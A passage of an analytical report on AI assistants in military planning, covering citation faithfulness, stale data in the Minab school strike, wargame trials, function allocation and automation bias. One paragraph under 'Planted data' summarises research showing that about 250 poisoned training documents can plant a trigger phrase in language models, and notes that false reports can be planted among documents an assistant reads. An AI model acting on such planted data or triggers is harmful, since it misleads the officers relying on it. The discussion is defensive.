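A citation may also support a claim without being what the model relied on. Wallat and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, found this for up to 57 percent of citations in their experiment. Suppose the model assumes from its training that bridges in the area are usable, then cites a report that agrees and passes over another because it disagrees. An officer who follows the link will see that the cited report supports the claim, but she won't learn that the other report exists.

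A tester can check whether an assistant's answer depends on the report it cites by changing that report. For example, if the assistant cites a report to say that a bridge is usable, the tester can replace it with one stating that the bridge is down, then ask again. If the assistant still calls the bridge usable, and nothing else in the files supports that, its answer doesn't depend on the cited report.

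### Files that the assistant never read

Even perfect citations show only what the assistant used. Suppose the staff has four reports on the northern road and the assistant can't open the latest one. It writes a good summary of the other three and cites each correctly. The officer reading it has no reason to suspect that a report is missing.

The same can happen whenever a file is missing, locked or in the wrong format. The safest remedy is to have ordinary software, rather than the model, report the gap. The software can list the files the assistant was supposed to read, log which ones the assistant opened, and print the difference at the top of the draft: "3 of 4 road reports read; this morning's engineer report would not open." This won't catch reports that nobody put on the list. For those, the staff needs a list of what it expects to receive, such as a daily report from each engineer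 unit, so that it can see when one hasn't arrived.

### Three layers of data

Every plan combines data of different ages and from different headquarters. Pfaff sorts the data into three layers, which correspond roughly to the strategic, operational and tactical levels of war. He takes this scheme from an unpublished monograph by Joseph O'Callaghan.

*Foundational data* are baseline information such as national maps, strategic intelligence, logistics networks, contracts and policy documents. They change slowly, and everything the system produces depends on them. *Contextual data* combine operational, intelligence, supply and public information to help commanders understand the situation and turn strategic aims into operations. *Situational data* come from sensors, weapons and operators, and change fastest.

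For the convoy, the bridge's position and load limit are foundational information. An assessment that the enemy has begun attacking bridges is contextual, and a driver's report from this morning is situational. Pfaff describes a way of joining these layers called object-based production, in which the system creates an entry for an object, such as the bridge, and collects information about it from every layer. An officer who opens that entry could see the driver's report beside the load limit, instead of having to look up the limit elsewhere.

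The layers need different rules for checking age, because a ten-year-old load limit may be fine while a ten-hour-old traffic report may be useless. But foundational data change slowly and everyone uses them as a reference, so people may stop asking whether they have changed. People may then assume that a new sensor report is wrong because it contradicts the baseline.

### The strike on a school in Minab

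On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the city of Minab and killed more than 150 people. An old baseline record appears to have contributed to the deaths. The case concerns targeting, but planning staffs rely on the same kinds of databases.

The school stood next to a base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been part of the same compound. By 2016, satellite images showed a fence and a separate entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017.

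Most of the dead were children, but the counts differ. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, 120 of them children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers. Weapons analysts identified fragments at the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a US missile that Iran does not have. Sources in Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, said the US military's early reviews also indicated that it was responsible. President Trump suggested without evidence that images of the fragments might be AI-generated.

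Accounts of what went wrong inside the military come mainly from unnamed officials, who describe two failures. In the first, an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. The main database kept listing the site as a military facility.

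In the second, Cohen's sources said that senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, reports that the alerts were built into the military's platform for developing targets and that some of the data were more than ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening sites first, leaving fixed sites until last.

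These failures call for different remedies. Connecting the two systems could have brought the analyst's note to the people choosing targets. A clearer display of dates would have done little for commanders who already had warnings and went ahead. The system might have needed to block their approval until someone had looked at a recent image. The warning's usefulness also depends on how many records carried it. If most of them did, commanders couldn't have used it to tell which one concealed a school.

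The role of AI is disputed. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (March 2026) reported that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the analysts who build target lists. The site had probably been on such a list long before the war. Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this error, since even an internet search could have revealed the school.

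Bloomberg's later account gives AI a larger role. Officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation said that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied too heavily on Palantir's Maven Smart System and expected it to flag outdated or conflicting intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was to blame. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* likewise reports no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself.

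Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The school may have come from the older list, so their account does not establish that Claude proposed it.

Most of these accounts are compatible. People could have failed to update the record, the software could have passed it on unchanged, and some users could have assumed the software was checking it. Speed would have made each of these problems worse. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven cut staff work on target lists from hours to minutes. Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the matter said these functions had already found some. This gives some support to Albergotti's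 view that AI could have helped, provided someone had set it to do such checks.

Official findings might settle the question, but the Pentagon has not released them. The investigating officer submitted a report to Central Command in April, according to Cohen, and the command held on to it. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported that the command's chief said in May that the investigation was coming to an end. The findings were still unpublished in late November, according to *How Did AI Fail Trump in His War Against Iran?*, the Iranian news agency ABNA's summary of a Newsweek analysis.

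A UN-backed fact-finding mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The White House dismissed the UN body to which the mission reports. The finding is about whether the attack was lawful and does not establish how much Maven contributed to it.

The most useful detail for a planning staff may be the disagreement over who was responsible for noticing old data. Palantir said it was not responsible. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was responsible for the quality of the data that went into Maven, but some users had come to expect the software to check it. The convoy's staff could easily end up in the same position if it assumes the assistant would flag an old bridge report. Each source that feeds the assistant should have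 a named person or program responsible for checking how old its data is.

### Secret sources

A complete record of sources can endanger them. If a report on a bridge came from someone who lives beside it, the enemy might be able to identify that person from the time of the report and the angle of a photograph, even if the record left out their name. A planning assistant that gathers such details in one place is also an attractive target for spies.

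The staff can do a good deal with less information about the sources. The screen could show an approximate date, the NATO grade and a code shared by all reports with a common origin. The officer would then know that two reports have the same origin without learning who made them. If the code is too revealing, an office with access to both sources could compare them and tell the staff to count the reports as one, but the staff would have to trust that office's judgment.

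Secrecy can also prevent the comparison. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technologies into Common Operating Picture* (Pfaff and Hickey, 2025) lists collecting data across formats and classification levels among the obstacles to using AI in planning. Cohen's sources said that during the Iran war, the Pentagon and Central Command restricted even basic planning details that the services used to share. One source called the effect "siloing". Two sections that can't see each other's sources may each pass on the same image in good faith.

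These limits are a reason to record more source information than the staff will see. An investigator with the right clearance can open the full record later, including origins that nobody could recover if the software had discarded them. Showing less also spares the officer a page of source details for every line of the plan.

### Planted data

A provenance record can be complete and accurate even when the information is false. Digital signatures can show that nobody has altered an image since the sensor took it. Pfaff mentions a related technique, data entanglement, which links records so that changing one means changing others, making tampering easier to detect. Neither technique would reveal that the enemy had laid a painted canvas over the gap in the bridge, because the image itself would be unaltered.

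Deception also makes the calculation for independent reports unreliable. Suppose two different satellites photograph the bridge on different days, and each image has a 75 percent chance of showing "usable" if the bridge is usable and a 25 percent chance if it is down. If the bridge was equally likely to be usable or down before the images arrived, and both show "usable", the probability that it is usable is again 90 percent. Now suppose that if the bridge is down, there is a 20 percent chance that the enemy has covered the gap with a decoy that looks just like a usable bridge from above.

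If the bridge is usable, the chance of two favourable images is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56 percent. If it is down, the chance is 0.2 × 0.5625 + 0.8 × 0.0625, or about 16 percent. The odds that the bridge is usable are therefore about 3.5 to 1 rather than 9 to 1, which lowers the estimate from 90 to 78 percent. Each further favourable image of the same kind raises the estimate by less, and it can't rise above 83 percent, because the same decoy would appear in all of them.

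An enemy can also plant text. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that about 250 malicious documents in the training data could make language models of several sizes produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Making a model misjudge one bridge would probably be harder. Planting a false report among the documents the assistant reads for a plan may be easier, but in that case the staff has a log and can find every claim that depended on the report.

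To tell the canvas decoy from a real bridge, the officer needs evidence such as images from a drone flying low enough to look under the span, or a report from an engineer who has walked across it.

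## Dividing the planning work between people and machines

An assistant could in principle send that drone, read its images, pick a route and issue the order with no officer involved, or it could do nothing until someone asks how long the southern road is. Engineers call dividing a job between people and machines "function allocation".

### Stages and degrees of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, set out the usual framework for dividing work between people and machines. They split a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A designer can set the degree of automation at each stage on a ten-level scale. At level 1, the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests a single option, at level 5 it carries out that option if a person approves, and at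 level 6 it carries it out unless the person objects within a limited time. At level 10 it decides and acts without consulting anyone.

A single system can use different levels at different stages, as *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) points out. An assistant might collect road reports unaided and then do no more than suggest a route. For the convoy, a sensible division might look like this:

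| Stage | Task | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Collect reports on roads and bridges | The assistant, though the officer can add sources or send the drone |
| Analysis | Compute movement times | A calculating program, with the distance and speed on display |
| Choice | Propose routes | The officer and the assistant |
| Choice | Decide what risk of lateness is acceptable | The commander |
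| Execution | Write and send the order | The assistant writes it, and an officer checks and sends it |

The officer loses little by giving up arithmetic that she can check, but the decision about risk belongs to the commander.

A staff can accidentally let the machine make that decision. The northern route comes first if the assistant ranks routes by average arrival time, but the southern route comes first if it ranks them by the chance of meeting the deadline. Whoever wrote the ranking rule has therefore made part of the commander's decision, probably months earlier and without knowing about this convoy. The commander should choose the rule or see both rankings.

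Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge a division of work mainly by its effects on people, including their workload and awareness of the situation. Experiments suggest that more automation usually helps until it fails. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students controlled simulated air traffic. Half had software that moved aircraft out of each other's way. The rest had software that only highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, so they had to judge which ones would come too close. Both programs missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts, and the students with the highlighting software resolved those faster.

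Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. It also appears in route planning. The review *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* describes a study in which participants performed better when a machine proposed the path than when they chose it themselves, but were less aware of the situation. *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* describes work by David Kaber and Mica Endsley that favoured an intermediate level of automation. In one of their best arrangements, people and machines shared the monitoring, planning and selection of options, and a person made the final decision.

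The effect may be a different size in military planning, because a staff often has hours to act while air traffic controllers have minutes. But a convoy leader who reaches a broken bridge is in much the same position as a student whose software has just missed a conflict between aircraft.

### What Donovan got wrong

In late May 2025, the US Army War College gave Donovan, a system made by Scale AI, to the players of a week-long classified wargame. The college's *Issue Papers* describe the game as the first classified wargame to focus on war plans at the level of a theatre army, the headquarters that runs Army forces across a whole region.

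Wilcox and Pfaff report that Donovan drew on its database to guess movement times. Its estimate of about ten hours for the southern route might be right. But if the officer then added a 30-kilometre detour for a convoy moving at 30 kilometres an hour, the estimate might not increase by the required hour.

Donovan also reasoned poorly about geography, which made its movement tables even less reliable. A system with this weakness might propose a detour around the northern bridge that later crosses the same bridge. Donovan also couldn't recall earlier rounds of work unless users managed its memory for it, so a bridge that an officer had ruled out could reappear in a later version of the plan.

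Wilcox and Pfaff don't say how often Donovan guessed wrong or by how much, so nobody can compare its record with a later system's. They explain that it didn't improve because the experimentation programme that paid for the licences had no way to fund further development. The vendor learned of the problems but wasn't paid to fix them.

Newer systems can avoid some of these failures by calling other programs. When asked about the southern route, the model sends a calculator the distance (240 kilometres), the speed (30 kilometres an hour) and the planned halts (2 hours). The calculator returns 10 hours, which the model puts in the draft. The model can also use map software to find a road that avoids the bridge, run the move in a simulator, or keep notes in a file and reread them later.

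The arithmetic is then right, but the inputs may still be wrong. If the model sends the length of the northern road by mistake, the calculator will return a precise result for the wrong road. The officer should therefore check the three inputs before the result.

Some staffs have worked around the weaknesses with simpler methods. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (2026) describes a game in November 2025 in which 32 officers used an AI assistant to judge the results of their moves. The officers laid a lettered and numbered grid over the map so that the assistant could refer to squares, and gave it tables of missile hit probabilities. In the sixth turn, the assistant found a fuel shortage at a staging base that the supply planners had not noticed.

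The officers still had to correct the AI. It underestimated enemy missile salvos, for example, and they had to restate the situation whenever the conversation exceeded its memory. The two groups with AI played nine turns in under three hours, while teams without it managed one or two. Nine appears to be the combined total, which would be four or five turns per group. The article also claims that hundreds of simulated runs within each turn made the nine turns equivalent to 900. It doesn't say what program ran them, and a language model can write out a table of probabilities without simulating anything.

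### Centaurs and minotaurs

Barry and Wilcox, writing for the Modern War Institute, classify partnerships between people and machines by which one directs the other. A partnership is a centaur, a term that the defence analyst Paul Scharre popularised, if the person directs the machine, and a minotaur if the machine directs the person. The convoy's officer is in a centaur if she picks two routes and has the assistant time them. If the assistant picks the route and she copies it into the order, she is in a minotaur, even though the order still has her name on it.

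They worry most about "minotaur drift", in which a staff slides from the first arrangement into the second without anyone deciding to make the change. An Army division's operations officer told them that when a staff is short of people or experience, it is often easier "to edit than create". Each edit may be reasonable, but after a month of editing, the staff may no longer be proposing any routes of its own.

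They give different advice for each level of war. At the strategic level, where leaders connect military force to political aims, they want people in charge, working with systems that combine generative AI with rule-based software. They would rule out minotaurs (teams in which machines direct people) at that level and allow them at lower levels only as a deliberate choice.

Barry and Wilcox see the greatest risk at the operational level, in the corps and division headquarters that run campaigns. These staffs are close enough to the fighting to be rushed, but still have to come up with new ideas. Barry and Wilcox would give them software that produces the same answer every time for calculations that take a talented planner several hours, such as how much time and fuel a brigade needs to travel from an airfield to its objective. They would let intelligence and artillery staffs use AI for plans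 one or two days ahead. But they would not let supply and planning teams use purely generative tools to develop courses of action, because such tools may suppress unusual ideas.

At the tactical level, they expect robots to keep struggling on the terrain that infantry cross, but they think small units need AI soon to help them make sense of information.

This advice is a judgement, and Barry and Wilcox say more experiments are needed. The level of war also seems only a rough guide to how much a machine should do. A theatre headquarters can easily check a fuel calculation, while a sergeant who sends a truck onto a weak bridge can't take the decision back. It may be better to ask whether someone can check the output in time and whether they can undo a mistake. Software that always gives the same answer is easier to check, but if it uses a wrong speed, it will repeat the error every time.

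Noll and McConnell (2026), in *Designing AI Integration*, take as their motto Garry Kasparov's conclusion that a weak chess player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong player with a machine and a worse process. Chess programs have since become so strong that human partners seldom improve their play. The same could happen with much of planning, though not with the commander's decision about risk.

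### A flawed first draft

On 18 July 2025, officers on a War College course for theatre army staffs played a wargame about the Pacific in which one team had access to Donovan, an AI tool. The organisers had discouraged the team from using AI at the start because of what they had seen in earlier games, but the players started using it as soon as the rules allowed.

Donovan's first plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the team took 30 minutes to notice. Even then, according to Wilcox and Metcalf, one player objected, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay. Wilcox and Metcalf blame anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

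Wilcox and Metcalf describe a single team and report no comparison with a team that started from a colleague's flawed draft. That comparison matters because a confident colonel can anchor a staff too. Their account does suggest that making people wait for the tool isn't enough. They don't mention the players writing down their own plan while they waited, and without one the players would have had nothing to compare with Donovan's.

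### Planning aloud and drawing on a map

A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division divided the work differently at the Army's training centre at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Its planners developed the courses of action by hand, at the map with the commander. Twelve hours into the planning, the lead planner put on a headset and talked through the chosen plan for 20 minutes, while the intelligence and artillery officers added details. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the order in the Army's format.

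Three captains on the brigade's staff, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, described for the Modern War Institute how AI pulled tasks and deadlines out of the division's order, which helped the brigade send its battalions a first warning within an hour. The brigade took about 23 hours to produce each of three full orders. That meets the rule that a headquarters should use no more than a third of the available time for planning, if the mission starts at least 69 hours after the division's order arrives.

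The tools' output read well but contained mistakes. The tools gave units the wrong names, swapped the lines that mark stages of an advance, and invented control measures that were not in the original order. Some time and distance calculations were off by 30 to 60 minutes. An error of an hour could ruin the convoy's plan, because if the convoy waits for the drone and then has to go south, it arrives after 11 hours, only an hour before the deadline.

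According to the captains, the section chiefs caught these errors thanks to training and discipline. It probably also helped that they could compare the draft with a plan they had made themselves. An officer who has just argued for the southern route will notice if the order says north. However, the captains were reporting on their own unit and give no figures for other brigades. They also had a reliable connection and unclassified tools, neither of which a brigade can count on in war.

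COA-GPT lets leaders at several headquarters direct the planning software by drawing on a shared map. The U.S. Army hopes this will reduce misunderstandings and cut planning from hours or days to seconds. It took the system to Project Convergence, its largest experiment, at Fort Irwin in California in July 2026, but published no performance figures from the event.

A drawing conveys locations better than reasons. The convoy's officer could trace the southern road and put a cross over the bridge, and the software wouldn't have to work out which bridge she meant. But her drawing wouldn't show that the convoy is carrying blood that a hospital needs within 12 hours, and without that information, the software can't tell which changes would defeat the plan's purpose. The brigade's spoken plan could include both the locations and the reasons, so a good system would probably record what planners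 say while they draw.

### Who turned to the machine

At the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, a small number of students had access to a language model in four of the five planning exercises of the 2024–25 academic year. Chapa and Cantu (2025) studied how they used it in *Human-Machine Planning*, drawing on surveys and the vendor's usage records. Students used the model most during mission analysis, when they were still exploring the problem, and less as the plan developed. The few who kept using it rated its later answers more highly, perhaps because they had learned to ask better questions, or because students who found it less useful had stopped using it.

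Students were keener to use the tool outside their own field. An artillery officer who had to play a supply planner, for example, was glad of the help. In the last and largest exercise, many students worked in their own specialities and often found that they already knew the information it gave them. Group members also tended to ask each other instead of using the tool.

This pattern is sensible but a little worrying, because an artillery officer learns most from the tool about supply but is also less likely to notice when its fuel figures are wrong. A staff could let such officers use the tool freely for background and have a supply specialist check any figure that goes into the plan. The Marine exercises can't show whether this would work, because Chapa and Cantu did not measure whether the tool improved the plans.

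### The Air Force's trials

At the Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) in downtown Las Vegas, software teams have up to two weeks to build tools for one part of battle management, the job of directing aircraft and other forces during a fight. Battle management decisions are quicker and narrower than most decisions an army staff makes.

Press accounts of the results differ, but the Air Force's own releases settle most of the figures. Henley covers the first trial in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025), the second in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, and the third in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

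| Trial | Task | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Work out which actions are possible, permitted and desirable | Crews with software took a seventh of the time | Software made errors about as often as people |
| July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | Software took under 10 seconds | Accuracy about the same as people's |
| September 2025 | Build courses of action | Software took under a minute, people about 19 minutes | 97 percent viable for the best tool, 48 percent for people |

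The main disagreement between sources is over how many more options machines produced than people in the July trial. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the machines produced ten options in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). According to the official release, the machines produced 30 times as many options. Two of the vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems, or some 300 per problem, so the ratio depends heavily on which tool is counted. The official figure is the better summary of the trial, and the general may have been describing a single problem.

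He also said that some of the machines' options would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of software that had chosen an infrared-guided weapon for cloudy weather. This is compatible with the official finding on accuracy, since a machine as accurate as people still makes mistakes. According to the release, only 70 percent of the recommendations were valid in one case, but a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent.

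The 97 percent score that makes the September result look much better for the machines came from the best of several tools, and the Air Force didn't publish the other scores. The trial's director, Colonel John Ohlund, gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems and put the crews under pressure. People had to absorb about 20 pages of new material and forgot some of it, while the best tools retained everything. Building courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model, and Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

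The simulation also left out most weather, though the organisers added some of its effects by hand, such as closed airfields. The infrared error in July had involved weather, so the September trial may have barely tested a kind of mistake that machines had recently made.

The bigger gap for dividing up the work is that the September figures compare machines with people, so they don't show whether a crew that starts from a machine's draft produces a better plan. The April trial did compare crews with and without software, but every crew worked without it first and then used it on similar problems, so practice may account for some of the gain. Henley's release, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, describes a further trial in July 2026 that measured crews with and without software, but it gives no results.

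Even Scale AI, which makes Donovan, thinks such evidence is scarce. Its paper *Agentic Warfare* says that promising pilots have included too little comparison, and recommends that every major wargame using AI compare staffs that have it with staffs that don't. As a vendor, Scale AI has an interest in more trials, but it has little reason to understate the existing evidence.

### Who should go first

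The same officer and the same assistant may produce different plans depending on which goes first. The officer can commit to an answer before seeing the assistant's, start from the assistant's draft, or make the plan herself and have the assistant look only for faults.

Committing first is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a tool so that people must think before they accept its advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several versions in 2021 with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, some had to wait for the advice, and others saw it only if they asked. These groups followed wrong advice less often than people who saw a recommendation and an explanation immediately. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance most, so a planning staff would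 probably switch the feature off if it could.

People can also anchor on their own first judgments. In a 2022 study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded their own findings first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Similarly, an officer who has already written "south" may dismiss a correct warning about a landslide on the southern road.

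A machine that criticises may avoid some of both problems. In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed that systems give evidence for and against the hypotheses a person wants to consider, instead of recommending answers. For the northern route, the assistant would report that a satellite image shows the bridge intact, that the image is three weeks old, and that a driver has seen trucks turning back, and would leave the officer to draw the conclusion.

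Thao Le, Miller and colleagues tested a version of this approach in 2024. People who saw evidence for and against each hypothesis made more accurate decisions than people who got a recommendation, and relied on the system less. They were also slightly more likely to ignore it when it would have helped. The tasks were much simpler than a military planning staff's, and someone had already listed the possible answers.

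Some staff exercises have used machines in this way. The 101st Airborne's executive officer had an AI tool write awkward questions for the brigade's planning meeting, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early. In Noll and McConnell's exercise, a group of students with no intelligence officer had Claude, Anthropic's model, follow 40 scripted reports and weigh five possible enemy plans. Claude ended up giving one plan a 60 to 65 percent chance and another 30 to 35 percent. The students thought it had given too little weight to the enemy's bridging equipment, and kept its assessment running as a second opinion. Noll and McConnell don't report which plan the enemy was following, so it isn't clear who was right.

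Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) describes a game in which questioning the AI assistant exposed one of the staff's assumptions. A friendly battalion of three companies had to pin down an enemy force of more than five. The assistant's result left the battalion at 75 percent strength and the enemy at 40 percent, which the officers thought far too optimistic. When they asked why, the assistant cited air and artillery support, which they had assumed would have little effect. They told it to treat both as weak, and the revised result put the battalion at 55 percent.

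This shows only that the first verdict depended on the assumption. It doesn't prove the verdict was sound, as the article claims, because nobody fought the battle. But the officers learned that they had made an assumption they had never discussed. They also found that long prompts detailing every friendly action biased the results in their own favour. A staff that wants unbiased criticism should therefore describe its plan briefly and give the enemy's capabilities as much space as its own.

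Criticizing a plan takes time, and so does making one first. Suppose the convoy has to leave in 90 minutes. Under the one-third rule, the headquarters has 30 minutes to plan. If its officers need 19 minutes to develop options, as the Air Force's crews did, they have 11 minutes left to compare them, choose one and write the order. If an assistant drafts a plan in one minute, they have 29 minutes left.

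That is a strong case for letting the machine write the first draft when time is short. The case is stronger for routine moves, where a staff can check the draft against many earlier ones, and for officers working outside their own field, whose first ideas may be of little use. Subordinate units also get any time the headquarters doesn't use.

But if the draft contains a flaw that takes as long to find as the one in July 2025, finding it will use up the 30 minutes. Before she opens the draft, the officer could spend the first two minutes writing down the deadline, the fuel and trucks available, and the bridge she doesn't trust. She can then check the draft against that list. The War College team's plan had failed on resources, so even this short list might have exposed the problem within minutes.

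## Keeping mental workload within limits

An officer with a list of things to check may still skip them when other work is waiting, or after a long run of good drafts from the assistant. Wilcox and Pfaff's demand that models manage cognitive load has to cover both cases, so minimizing the officer's workload isn't always best.

### Measuring workload

Researchers usually measure mental workload with a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their own effort, frustration and performance. The simplest version averages the six ratings.

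Suppose the officer plans the convoy by hand. She gives 80 for mental demand, 10 for physical demand, 60 for time pressure, 80 for effort, 40 for frustration and 30 for performance, where a high number means she did badly. Her score, the average of the six ratings, is 50. With a finished plan from the assistant, she gives 20 for mental demand, effort, frustration and performance. The other two ratings stay the same, and her score is 25. The vendor could truthfully report that the assistant halved her workload, but the score doesn't show whether she has stopped adding up march times or thinking about the bridge.

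Evaluators can also leave out some of the scales. *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026), which tested an AI-assisted drone system with seven participants, used only the scales for mental demand, effort and frustration. For a staff working to a deadline, time pressure would also be worth measuring.

Another method is to give people a second task and see how much attention they have left for it. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025), participants looked for yellow vehicles on the camera feeds of two self-driving vehicles and also counted people, bags and barrels in still pictures. In a planning exercise, the officer might have to answer routine radio messages. If her replies slow down, the plan is probably taking more of her attention. However, the messages add to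 her load, and she may neglect the plan to answer them.

Instruments can record physiological signs such as pupil size and heart rate continuously without interrupting planners. But light also affects pupil size, and fear or coffee can affect heart rate, so a reading alone isn't enough to tell whether mental workload caused the change.

Measures of workload can disagree. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect On Operator Workload* (2016), people rerouted a convoy using software that showed them varying amounts of its reasoning. Workload fell slightly on the questionnaire's overall score as the software showed more, but the physiological measures did not agree. The questionnaire's separate scales helped to explain the difference. People who saw the most information made more effort and were also more complacent about the software's suggestions, neither of which the overall score revealed.

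### Too much work and too little

People with too much to do skip checks and rely on what they expect to see. In 1988 the crew of the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), online participants supervised simulated drones that explained their own decisions. Their median workload score was 66 in one of the calmer scenarios and 86 in one where several events came at once and a drone failed to respond properly. The median was 74 when several events came at once but people didn't have to look away from the map to a video feed, so part of the load seems to have come from the screen layout.

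The number of machines may matter less than how much supervision each one needs. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024) found no significant difference in overall workload when pilots took responsibility for more of the drone company Wing's aircraft. It concludes that this debunks the theory that more drones mean worse performance, but one company's procedures are limited evidence for such a general claim.

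Too little work causes a different problem. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer moving round a dial and report its occasional double jumps. Within about half an hour they were missing more of the jumps. An officer who approves one sound draft after another has a similar job, because errors in the drafts are rare and she has nothing to do between them.

A headquarters could judge whether an officer's workload is right by checking whether she still opens the bridge report and notices that it is old, since no questionnaire score marks the right level. If she stops checking because drafts arrive every two minutes, the headquarters should slow them down. If she stops because she has approved forty drafts in a row without finding a problem, she should do more of the planning herself.

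### How often people follow a wrong machine

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it. It leads people to act on wrong advice and to do nothing when the machine gives no warning. An officer might send the convoy north because the assistant lists a broken bridge as usable, or she might never ask about the bridge because the assistant didn't mention it.

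In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries the aircraft-identification task that West Point cadets did later. Participants could change their answer after seeing advice that was right or wrong at random. Those with the least background in AI changed their answer about 20 percent of the time after AI advice. The rate was 25 percent among people with a moderate background and 16 percent among those with the most.

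This suggests that a little knowledge of AI may make people more trusting, and a lot may make them less so. But the experiment compared different people rather than following anyone as they learned, so it can't show how a short training course would affect a staff. Changing an answer also wasn't always a mistake, since some of the advice was right. Skill at the task mattered too. People who got every practice aircraft right changed their answer 18 percent of the time after AI advice, while those who got none right did so more than 25 percent of the time.

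The later experiment at West Point separated good changes from bad ones. When the AI contradicted a person's first answer and the picture was clear enough to check, the 236 cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time, and 702 civilians of similar age and education did so 9.0 percent of the time. The researchers think military training may explain the difference. The cadets had also scored higher in practice, with 77 percent compared with the civilians' 52 percent, which is barely better than guessing. But the difference persisted when the researchers allowed for practice scores.

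People far more often made the opposite error, keeping a wrong answer after the AI had given them the right one. This happened in about 45 percent of cases in both groups, so a staff that trains only against over-reliance may be working on the smaller problem. The experiment didn't test whether people fail to act when the machine gives no warning, an error that could matter more in planning.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School found much heavier reliance on AI. Participants worked on puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer, with a chatbot they were free to ignore. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, with a confident explanation each time.

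In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0 percent when it was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it about 80 percent of the time. Having the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65 to 77 percent, although about half of its answers were wrong.

The 80 percent figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people give the same wrong answers without its help. The fall from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a better measure of the harm.

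The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. They followed the chatbot's wrong answers no more often than people with no time limit did (72.3 versus 74.6 percent). Time pressure mainly damaged their own reasoning, lowering accuracy on a puzzle without the chatbot from 46.9 to 32.6 percent. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, those with the time limit solved 71.3 percent of the puzzles when it was right and 12.1 percent when it was wrong. A military staff in a hurry would similarly gain a lot from a good assistant but would have little chance of recovering from a bad one's mistakes.

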